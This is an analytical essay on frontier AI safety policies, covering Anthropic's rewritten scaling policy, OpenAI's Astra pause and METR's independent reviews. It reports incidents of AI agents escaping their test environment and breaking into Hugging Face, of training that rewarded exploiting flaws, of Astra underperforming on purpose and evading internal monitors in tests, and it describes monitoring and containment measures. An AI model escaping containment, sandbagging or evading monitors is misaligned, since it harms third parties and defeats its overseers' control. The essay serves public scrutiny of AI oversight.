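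Checking is not enough if the rival cares more about winning than about safety. Its reward for continuing alone might then be 5 instead of 3, so it would continue whatever the careful company did. Only a law or some other penalty could change that.

The 0 for pausing alone is the easiest number to dispute. Williams and Freund suggest that a pause would have credibly signaled serious risk and could have spurred others to act. If this effect raised the value of pausing alone from 0 to 2, the careful company should pause whatever its rival did. The table also treats a pause as all or nothing, though a company might survive a six-week delay but not a two-year one.

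### Karnofsky's case and his critics

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had pushed for it for about a year. He wanted these policies to make companies work harder on safeguards and to give regulators something to build on. He says nobody designed them mainly to make one company pause alone. By his account, the old policy was good at making Anthropic work harder on safeguards for ASL-3, because people all over the company had to cooperate to make the models hard to misuse.

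He thinks it worked badly for the higher levels. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to have security against state-backed thieves ready by then without stopping development, perhaps for years. This gave the company a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund count this incentive among Anthropic's main justifications, since it could mislead the public about the risk.

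Karnofsky's other main argument concerns the long period in which a company can show neither that a model is safe nor that it is dangerous. The laboratory trial with novices established neither. He expects that a company that paused alone on such evidence would seem to be crying wolf.

Later events give his point about incentives some support. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic declared the automated-research threshold met, based on what it expected from future models. However, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. The declaration had much milder consequences for Anthropic than it would have had under the old rules. Karnofsky intended this, but it also makes the declaration weaker evidence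 of restraint.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to support it. They reason that Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or left it in the policy and used the escape clause, which would have tempted the company to understate its marginal risk. They prefer an honest retreat to either. They also value the reports on internal models, which no other leading developer was publishing in such a structured way.

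Williams and Freund still object that a report admitting to unacceptable risk while defending a release will not alarm people the way a pause would, and that other companies may copy the retreat without copying the reports. The Future of Life Institute's findings on OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta suggest that pledges did weaken elsewhere, though they do not show that Anthropic caused it. Williams and Freund also think Anthropic could have made more promises that did not depend on anyone else, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases its most capable models. They describe the company as "grading its own homework". Anthropic has partly answered this criticism by giving the trust power over outside reviews.

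They also told Anthropic to follow its own logic and campaign harder for regulation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the company's chief executive has since proposed a federal law with risk assessments, audits, evaluators working inside companies and limits on the speed of development.

Mowshowitz is harsher, saying that Anthropic broke promises on which people had relied. He agrees that it was right to announce the change openly, and he credits it for standing firm in its dispute with the Pentagon over military use. But the campaigner Oliver Habryka told him that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. Some people had made career decisions based on such assurances. Mowshowitz also points out that version 2 let Anthropic lower its safeguards only when a rival had already crossed a threshold or was about to. Under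 version 3, Anthropic can be the first to cross one.

Karnofsky replied that the policy had always allowed revisions, including in response to less careful rivals, though he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it was binding. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, conceded that the company had misjudged how politics and coordination would develop, but said the new commitments still mattered because outsiders could verify more. Habryka replied that a company cannot find out which firm commitments work by making them and then changing them. This is the strongest objection to the rewrite. The policy did allow revisions, but if Anthropic can revise a promise whenever it becomes hard to keep, outsiders should put little trust in any promise that has not yet been hard to keep.

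### The promises that depend on competitors

In Appendix A of the policy, Anthropic says what it will do in three situations. In one of them, it has or is about to have a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay development and release until it can argue convincingly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

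If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a convincing safety case, it will match their overall level of protection and delay its own models until it does. This promise doesn't apply if even one of those competitors is careless or secretive.

In the remaining situation, a competitor has adopted a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will then make "a significant effort" to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

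In terms of the payoff table, these are promises to pause when a company has a clear enough lead to pause alone or knows that its rivals are being careful. The design is sensible, but neither situation may ever arise. Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a clear lead will be rare and brief. Strong evidence that every rival is being careful requires a kind of checking that Anthropic says does not yet exist. The company adds that it may pause in other circumstances, and would strongly consider doing so, but that leaves the decision entirely to its own judgement.

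### How the promises ended

Anthropic rewrote its main promise, to pause, before that promise ever applied. Anthropic fears that if it paused alone, careless rivals would take over, but it states in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". No public evidence shows that it released a model in breach of the old pause rule. People who relied on the promise still lost its protection. Karnofsky's long campaign for the change is evidence that no single model prompted it. But Anthropic dropped the threshold for entry-level research just as it was becoming hard to rule out that a model had reached it.

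Anthropic kept the ASL-3 promise after narrowing the security standard. Doing so took staff time, and its classifiers blocked some legitimate requests. The company broke the three-month testing rule by three days, which hardly matters. No publicly known situation has yet tested the promises in Appendix A that would require a delay.

Anthropic has also held back when no rule required it to. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks in the summer. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research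 on making later models more capable. It has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

These delays weaken the claim that a company in a race would suffer too much if it slowed down alone. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. But Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news, so investors apparently did not expect it to suffer much. Mowshowitz had promised to admit that he was wrong if Anthropic ever made a long and costly pause. Whether six weeks is long enough is debatable, and outsiders cannot easily tell what the delay cost. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might have finished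 training one set of models and moved its computers on to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway.

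## OpenAI's Astra model: a safety threshold that led to a pause

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause before the promise ever applied. OpenAI had a similar rule in its safety framework, and in August 2026 its Astra model came close enough to the threshold for the rule to apply. OpenAI stopped part of its work on Astra, strengthened its safeguards and released the model in September. But a few weeks before the August announcement, other OpenAI models had escaped their tests and broken into another company's computers, so OpenAI had two reasons to slow down.

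### What High and Critical require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second version of a policy the company first published in December 2023. It covers a model's abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and improving AI itself. OpenAI limits it to severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High makes an existing danger significantly worse, while one that reaches Critical creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. The table shows how the thresholds apply to cybersecurity.

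| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| The model can | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the search for useful security flaws and their exploitation | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a broad goal |
| During development | OpenAI secures the model against theft, and guards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use | OpenAI sufficiently minimises the risk whether or not it plans a release, and halts development until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough |
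| Before release | OpenAI sufficiently minimises the risk of misuse | OpenAI does the same for the greater danger |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. Senior management makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it. Employees can report suspected breaches, which OpenAI promises to investigate. The company brings in outside testers if it thinks a model warrants them and suitable ones are available.

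In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet written the standard that a Critical model would have to meet. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out this gap and concluded that the policy was not much of a commitment. OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Halting until a standard exists is a sensible rule, but OpenAI can end the halt by writing the standard itself, without outside approval.

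### The clause on careless rivals

The 2025 version also contains a competitor clause. If another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and have evidence that they are stronger.

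Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. Its conditions help by making a secret retreat a breach of the policy, but they do much less to limit how far OpenAI could retreat. A rival with almost no safeguards would set a very low minimum, and OpenAI itself decides whether the overall risk has grown. It could therefore justify a large retreat on grounds of marginal risk.

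### The Hugging Face incident

During OpenAI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI later published a technical report on the breach. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also reached a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs, a user's account at another service, and OpenAI's own internal systems. State attorneys general have since begun asking questions.

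An internal research model was responsible for most of the incident, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI had deliberately lowered both models' safeguards for the tests, and it attributes their actions to attempts to complete those tests. It also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting flaws when their intended tools did not work. After retrospective tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident.

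OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents earlier. The agents had hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site as early as May, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026). At about the same time, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led it to respond sooner.

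The company was also not monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Yet OpenAI had identified the danger in its framework a year earlier, warning that a model able to get past test barriers or monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk. At the High level, however, the framework required safeguards against such misbehaviour only for large-scale internal use and did not mention test runs. OpenAI had in effect published the assumption that its containment would hold, but had not checked it well enough.

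### What OpenAI paused

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber abilities. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and said Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. The table draws on that announcement and two later OpenAI posts, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026).

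| When | What OpenAI stopped | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the July breach | Research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access | The incident |
| For two weeks after the breach | Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on the latest models meant for release, including some of Astra's training | The incident |
| From 7 August | Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security controls | The Critical threshold |
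| Until 28 August | The largest planned run of reinforcement learning, for future versions of Astra | Both |

Work on Astra never stopped completely. Some of it already met the new controls, and OpenAI moved safety research to the more secure systems first. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the delay might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

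OpenAI says the new security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gives a figure only for monitoring. Small detectors now check a model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

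OpenAI's figure is that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used for the inference (running of models) it covers, though this varies a good deal between tasks. Constantin's description, "a fifth of the machine, spent watching the machine", is an overstatement because the figure excludes the company's other computing. If monitored inference took up half of OpenAI's computing power, the monitoring would add about 10% to the total. That is still a large recurring expense, and a company could not keep it up for long just for appearances.

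### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

OpenAI acted before it was sure that Astra had crossed the threshold. Its framework supports this caution, because it requires extra safeguards during development for any model that OpenAI expects to reach Critical. If OpenAI had waited for proof, Astra would have lacked those safeguards during the riskiest period.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI obeyed the rule about halting development. On 1 September it announced that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold. In the same post it said that a Critical model's safeguards must robustly prevent attackers from using the model for the most dangerous kinds of hacking, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes on its own. OpenAI then declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. Because it classified the model as Critical, stated the standard and judged that Astra met it all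 at once, on paper it never had to halt development.

This is consistent with the framework's wording, and OpenAI had spent several weeks on real safeguards by then. But the standard is too general for an outsider to use, because it sets no limit on how often a safeguard may fail and no deadline for containing a model.

### Release, and a withdrawn successor

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning and two days after the formal finding. It initially gave a small group of testers access to the most advanced cybersecurity abilities and planned to widen access for defenders later. It also monitors outside users' sessions whenever the model uses tools, and can stop actions that look unauthorised. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might interrupt long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

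Astra did clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests. When OpenAI tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, that gave a model a very hard task and the chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving it. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

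Neither result proves a limit. An attacker can keep trying until one of the remaining 8.5% of requests gets through, although other safeguards might still catch it. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% even after 100 independent tests without an attack. Six days after release, OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), saying that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. The company recorded this and later corrections in a dated change log, which is good practice, but did not say there whether outside critics prompted them.

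The system card also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol because it is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers told it to underperform deliberately, it did so without detection. It also sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks, again on testers' instructions. OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety rules overall. Even so, OpenAI released its most dangerous model yet while one of its main safeguards was getting weaker, though it deserves credit for disclosing this.

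OpenAI withdrew the planned release of a successor, GPT-6.1, at the end of September. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, expected a delay, but the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026) reported that the company would not release the model at all and had paused training of its most advanced models. That pause was either the summer's or a new one that began after OpenAI restarted its largest run in August.

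### The warnings from staff

On 29 September The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the breach, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no safeguards in response.

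OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns and acts promptly on flaws that outside researchers report. He also said that OpenAI had slowed some development and recognised that it had to improve its safety work faster, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026). In the reported reply, Pusateri did not explain what happened to the two employees' warning.

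The newspaper saw the emails, so there is little doubt that the employees warned the company. The claim that nothing changed rests on their word, though it fits Pachocki's admission that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped. Better monitoring might not have been enough, since an alert reached staff on 27 June and they let the test continue. But the employees had found the right weakness while there was still time to fix it. They had access to the facts and a way to report them, but the framework set no deadline for an answer and did not require anyone to delay the tests.

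Other staff have since criticised OpenAI openly. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports that David Robinson, who says he led the writing of safety reports for major launches, resigned and argued that the company's habit of learning by trial and error "guarantees periodic failures". Three other employees said OpenAI had dismissed them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said it had fired them for mishandling sensitive information. If the three are right, their dismissals give other employees good reason not to raise safety concerns.

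### Was it the framework or the incident?

In Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI described its tighter safeguards as part of a broader rise in standards as models become more capable, not simply a response to the breach. The order of events only partly supports this. The two-week training pause came after the breach, and OpenAI says it was meant to secure its training systems. Nothing in the framework had made the company stop training before then, even though its staff had warned it and its agents had already reached the internet.

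The framework probably mattered more after 7 August. OpenAI had defined the Critical level long before Astra existed, so it could not easily treat the test results as just another improvement. The finding led it to restrict all Astra work that lacked the new controls and to explain publicly why the model was safe enough to release. OpenAI would have had to take both steps even without the breach, but it might have been less thorough because it would not have known how badly its test environments could fail.

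The incident and the framework both had an effect, but the incident did more to stop the training, and the framework did more to set the terms of the release. This is a mixed result for a policy meant to prevent severe harm. The thresholds may also have been triggered too late. By the time OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model, the research model had already broken into another company's systems without anyone asking it to. That intrusion resembles the part of the Critical definition that covers new kinds of attack carried out from a broad goal. OpenAI could answer that the definition requires well-protected targets, and that one intrusion does not show the model could repeat it against them.

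### The unfinished rewrite

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would revise the framework to cover training as well as release. It had once expected to finish an update before any model became Critical, but its *Path to Astra*, which announced that Astra had crossed the threshold, still linked to the April 2025 version. By early December OpenAI had apparently not published a new version. Its separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, deals with legal duties and leaves the older policy in force.

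The competitor clause is therefore still in effect. OpenAI did not invoke it when announcing Astra, and instead justified the release by the strength of its own safeguards. This is mildly encouraging, but the clause is untested because OpenAI has not had to choose publicly between keeping its safeguards and catching up with a careless rival.

OpenAI has also described new practices outside the framework. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published in November, covers research, internal use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops a run if monitoring detects that the model has got online. For research work, it can also cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The automatic stop addresses the mistake of 27 June, when people saw an alert and let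 the test continue. The 35 seconds do not include the time a model could misbehave before anyone noticed and gave the order.

The three dismissed employees told NPR in October that they worried OpenAI might walk back a recent safety commitment. OpenAI replied that it had not abandoned the commitment.

Holding back a release would not remove the danger either. In August OpenAI acknowledged that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable. The Hugging Face incident had already shown this risk, since OpenAI had never released the model that did most of the damage.

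## METR's reviews: what an outside assessor could see and say

Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves whether their models had crossed a threshold, and most outsiders could check those decisions only against what the companies chose to publish. METR, the nonprofit that counted the twelve safety frameworks, has seen more. Since 2025 it has read unpublished drafts of Anthropic's risk reports and questioned the company about them. In autumn 2026 it spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. The companies agreed to all of this voluntarily and set many of the terms.

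### Who pays METR

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) began as ARC Evals, a team inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and became independent at the end of 2023. According to METR's *Updates*, it published an outline of responsible scaling policies in September 2023, the month Anthropic adopted the first one, and explained why it found them promising. METR therefore helped promote the kind of policy whose results it now reviews.

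Donors fund METR's work. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR accepts no payment for evaluations, although AI companies give it access to models and free tokens, the units of text by which they normally charge. METR uses the tokens for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it does not need any AI company's money. However, only the companies can give it access to their unreleased models, so it still depends on their cooperation.

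A company that shares secrets with an outside assessor also takes a risk, because thieves can then try to steal them from the assessor. Earlier in 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to access public AI models, and they later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, and it published an account of both incidents.

### How the access grew

The table uses METR's own descriptions of its main reviews.

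| Published | Subject | What METR had to work with |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Redacted and unredacted drafts, and further evidence in writing and conversation |
| March 2026 | Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | An unredacted version and other internal material |
| May 2026 | The part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research | Internal material, some of it from an earlier review |
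| May 2026 | AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Each company's most capable internal models, and information on how it used and monitored them |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1, before release | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days with the model |
| November 2026 | The speed of AI research at Anthropic, and the same part of its August risk report | Training data and forecasts, scores for unreleased models, staff interviews and the private version of the report |

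METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed the claim that the risk of sabotage by two models was very low but not negligible. Sabotage meant actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR asked for more evidence than the drafts contained and received it, which led to several revisions of both the report and the review. METR warned at the time that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

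If a company fixes every fault in its report during review, readers of the published version never learn how good the first one was. METR (2026) addressed this in March by reviewing two versions of the Opus 4.6 report, dated 11 February and 3 March, and publishing both reviews with an explanation of how they differed. It expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the later version, and promised another review if Anthropic made other changes that affected METR's opinion.

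METR staff have also spent three weeks working inside Anthropic and three inside OpenAI, testing the systems that monitor the companies' own AI agents, and found weaknesses at both. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected live systems, but METR had not verified this when Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) appeared in November.

### May 2026: the right conclusion on weak evidence

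In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR agreed that the risk was very low but didn't think the report adequately supported that conclusion. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed.

Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey of Anthropic staff about how they used the model. METR objected to the sample size, the coarse answer options and the way Anthropic had framed the survey. It had found in earlier research that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic had also wrongly counted one missing answer as a no in its summary.

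One answer can matter a good deal in a small survey. Suppose a company asks 20 employees whether a model could replace a colleague, and all 20 say no. By the arithmetic used for a clean safety test, up to 14% of similar employees might still say yes. If one of the 20 actually left the question blank and would have said yes, the upper bound rises to 22%.

METR also found a gap in the argument. Anthropic had considered whether its models could take over research completely, but a model could contribute to the same danger long before that by substantially speeding up AI research. METR recommended a larger survey with finer answer options, and asked Anthropic to report other evidence that would give earlier warning of progress.

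METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the model's release. Its own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated one. The tests are much stronger evidence, since a company whose model had automated a field might well keep quiet about it. But if the tests had indicated that the model could do this work, people would already have been using it for months. A safety argument has to be good enough when the company decides to release the model, and by METR's account this one was not.

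METR again published two reviews. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines of the second, but told readers to rely on the first, which assessed the report as METR had originally received it. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR says the report relied heavily on evidence the public could not see, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this evidence through other projects, but did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

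### Four companies, each free to leave

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw written reasoning. METR wrote each company a private report, and the company then decided which non-public facts METR could include in the public one. METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it highly robust against security measures. It expected that to change substantially within months.

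The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made small changes in response to their comments. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements, some of which required it to submit reports for approval. But it says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

The most damaging term allowed a company to withdraw for any reason, without public notice, until it had approved some of its non-public information for the report. A company that disliked its private report could therefore have kept itself out of the public one. The four named companies all stayed, but readers cannot know whether a fifth withdrew. The right to withdraw also gave each company bargaining power over what METR published, even if the company never used it.

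Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted these changes only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It says some details that supported its main claims were removed without a note. It also says it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

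METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment. Any careful reviewer drops claims she cannot defend, but in borderline cases a wish to stay on good terms with the company could easily influence the decision. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on safety or ability. This probably harmed the public more than dropping individual claims did, because customers and regulators cannot reward the most careful developer if they do not know which one it is.

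METR stands by its conclusions and wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what the assessor and the public should see. A reader commented on the report's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That describes the problem fairly, although the reader could describe it only because METR had been candid.

The terms did not improve steadily after that. In September, METR (2026) summarized its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic's system card. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final version. METR disclosed this in a note on independence at the top, but readers of the summary still cannot tell which words Anthropic changed.

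### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". It said it could not publish everything that bears on safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead see the information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic said evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they assess. METR is financially independent, but its operational independence is less clear, since it cannot do this kind of work unless a company gives it access.

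METR's largest review was nearly finished by then. It ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny. That is roughly six months of work for one person. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR got more than it had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

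METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were highly uncertain, and said a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade, so it is a weaker guide to open-ended work.

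Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Analysis | Recent speed compared with earlier speed |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
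| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not choices such as which models to include. Brinsa adds that most of the alternative analyses fit the data about equally well, so the range from 1.1 to 2.9 is the better guide. A value of 1.1 would mean that Anthropic has hardly sped up, and 2.9 would mean that it makes almost three years of progress in one year. METR suggests that the figure for all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

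Through inside access, METR learned when each unreleased model had become available to most Anthropic employees, so it could place those models on the same timeline as the public ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that the recent internal models raised this estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier system card, to about 1.9. He writes that one could have argued from the public models alone that there had been a single jump and no lasting change of pace.

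METR guessed AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October, again with substantial uncertainty. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers disagreed about the causes, and one thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, consistent with its criticism of the staff survey in May. Even an accurate figure would be a poor guide to how fast the models improve, because an experiment that takes an hour to write may still wait days for computing power.

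Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) have already built on these estimates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They use a speed-up of about 1.7 times, which is AI's own effect if it caused 80% of a doubling (2 to the power of 0.8). After METR's report, all of them forecast that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The forecaster who expected it soonest had previously given it even odds of arriving before 2029.

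Bot Mutiny describes two awkward episodes that METR disclosed. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped the check halfway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. The check would have been a useful test of how much the company really puts into safety. In the other episode, a member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

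### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its August risk report two days after METR's assessment began. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes a 186-page document covering February to July. Two of the report's four risk ratings had worsened, though neither went above "low". One worsened after Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. Anthropic also rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence than before, because its best tests had become too easy for the models.

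In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Press coverage repeated this, including Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic was less sure in the private version, which METR read. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

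The public sentence matched the central estimate, so it was not false, but it was misleading because 1.97 is so close to 2 that a small measurement error would change the answer. If the error were symmetrical, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the true figure would have about a 44% chance of being above 2. Anthropic believed its estimate was on the high side, which would lower that chance, but plainly not to a level it considered negligible. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

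The difference matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated research also applies at a doubling. METR thought the company's mid-July models might already have crossed that threshold, though it agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from them was low. Commercial secrecy is a poor excuse for the omission, because "Not yet by a factor of 2" already gave competitors a fair idea of Anthropic's speed. They would have gained very little from learning that the company was unsure.

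METR could find the discrepancy only because it had both the public and private versions, and no rule had required Anthropic to provide the private one. Under the company's policy, its Long-Term Benefit Trust could have demanded an outside review, but *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the August document, points out that the trust had not done so. METR's review appeared twelve weeks after the risk report. If METR's main estimate is right, Anthropic made as much progress in those twelve weeks as it would have made in more than five months at its earlier pace, while the public had only the August wording.

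### The declaration of 10 November

Five days after METR's report, Anthropic declared in an amended securities filing for its planned share sale that it had met its threshold for automated research. It said it had relied on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

The order of events suggests that METR's review influenced the declaration, but does not prove it. Anthropic had conceded privately in August that it might have passed a factor of two, so it could have been moving towards the declaration anyway. Its next models may also have changed its expectations. It was about to sell shares to the public, and its lawyers had reason to prefer a cautious statement because a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors in a securities filing. The review may have affected the timing or wording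 without being the main cause.

Anthropic also stopped short of what some at METR believed. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works there but did not describe herself as part of the team, as concluding from METR's report and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold. By relying on future models, Anthropic could declare the threshold met without conceding that its July models had crossed it, so this was at most a partial correction.

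The distinction may affect later reviews, because Anthropic requires outside review only of reports on models past this threshold. A declaration about future models does not obviously extend that requirement to current ones.

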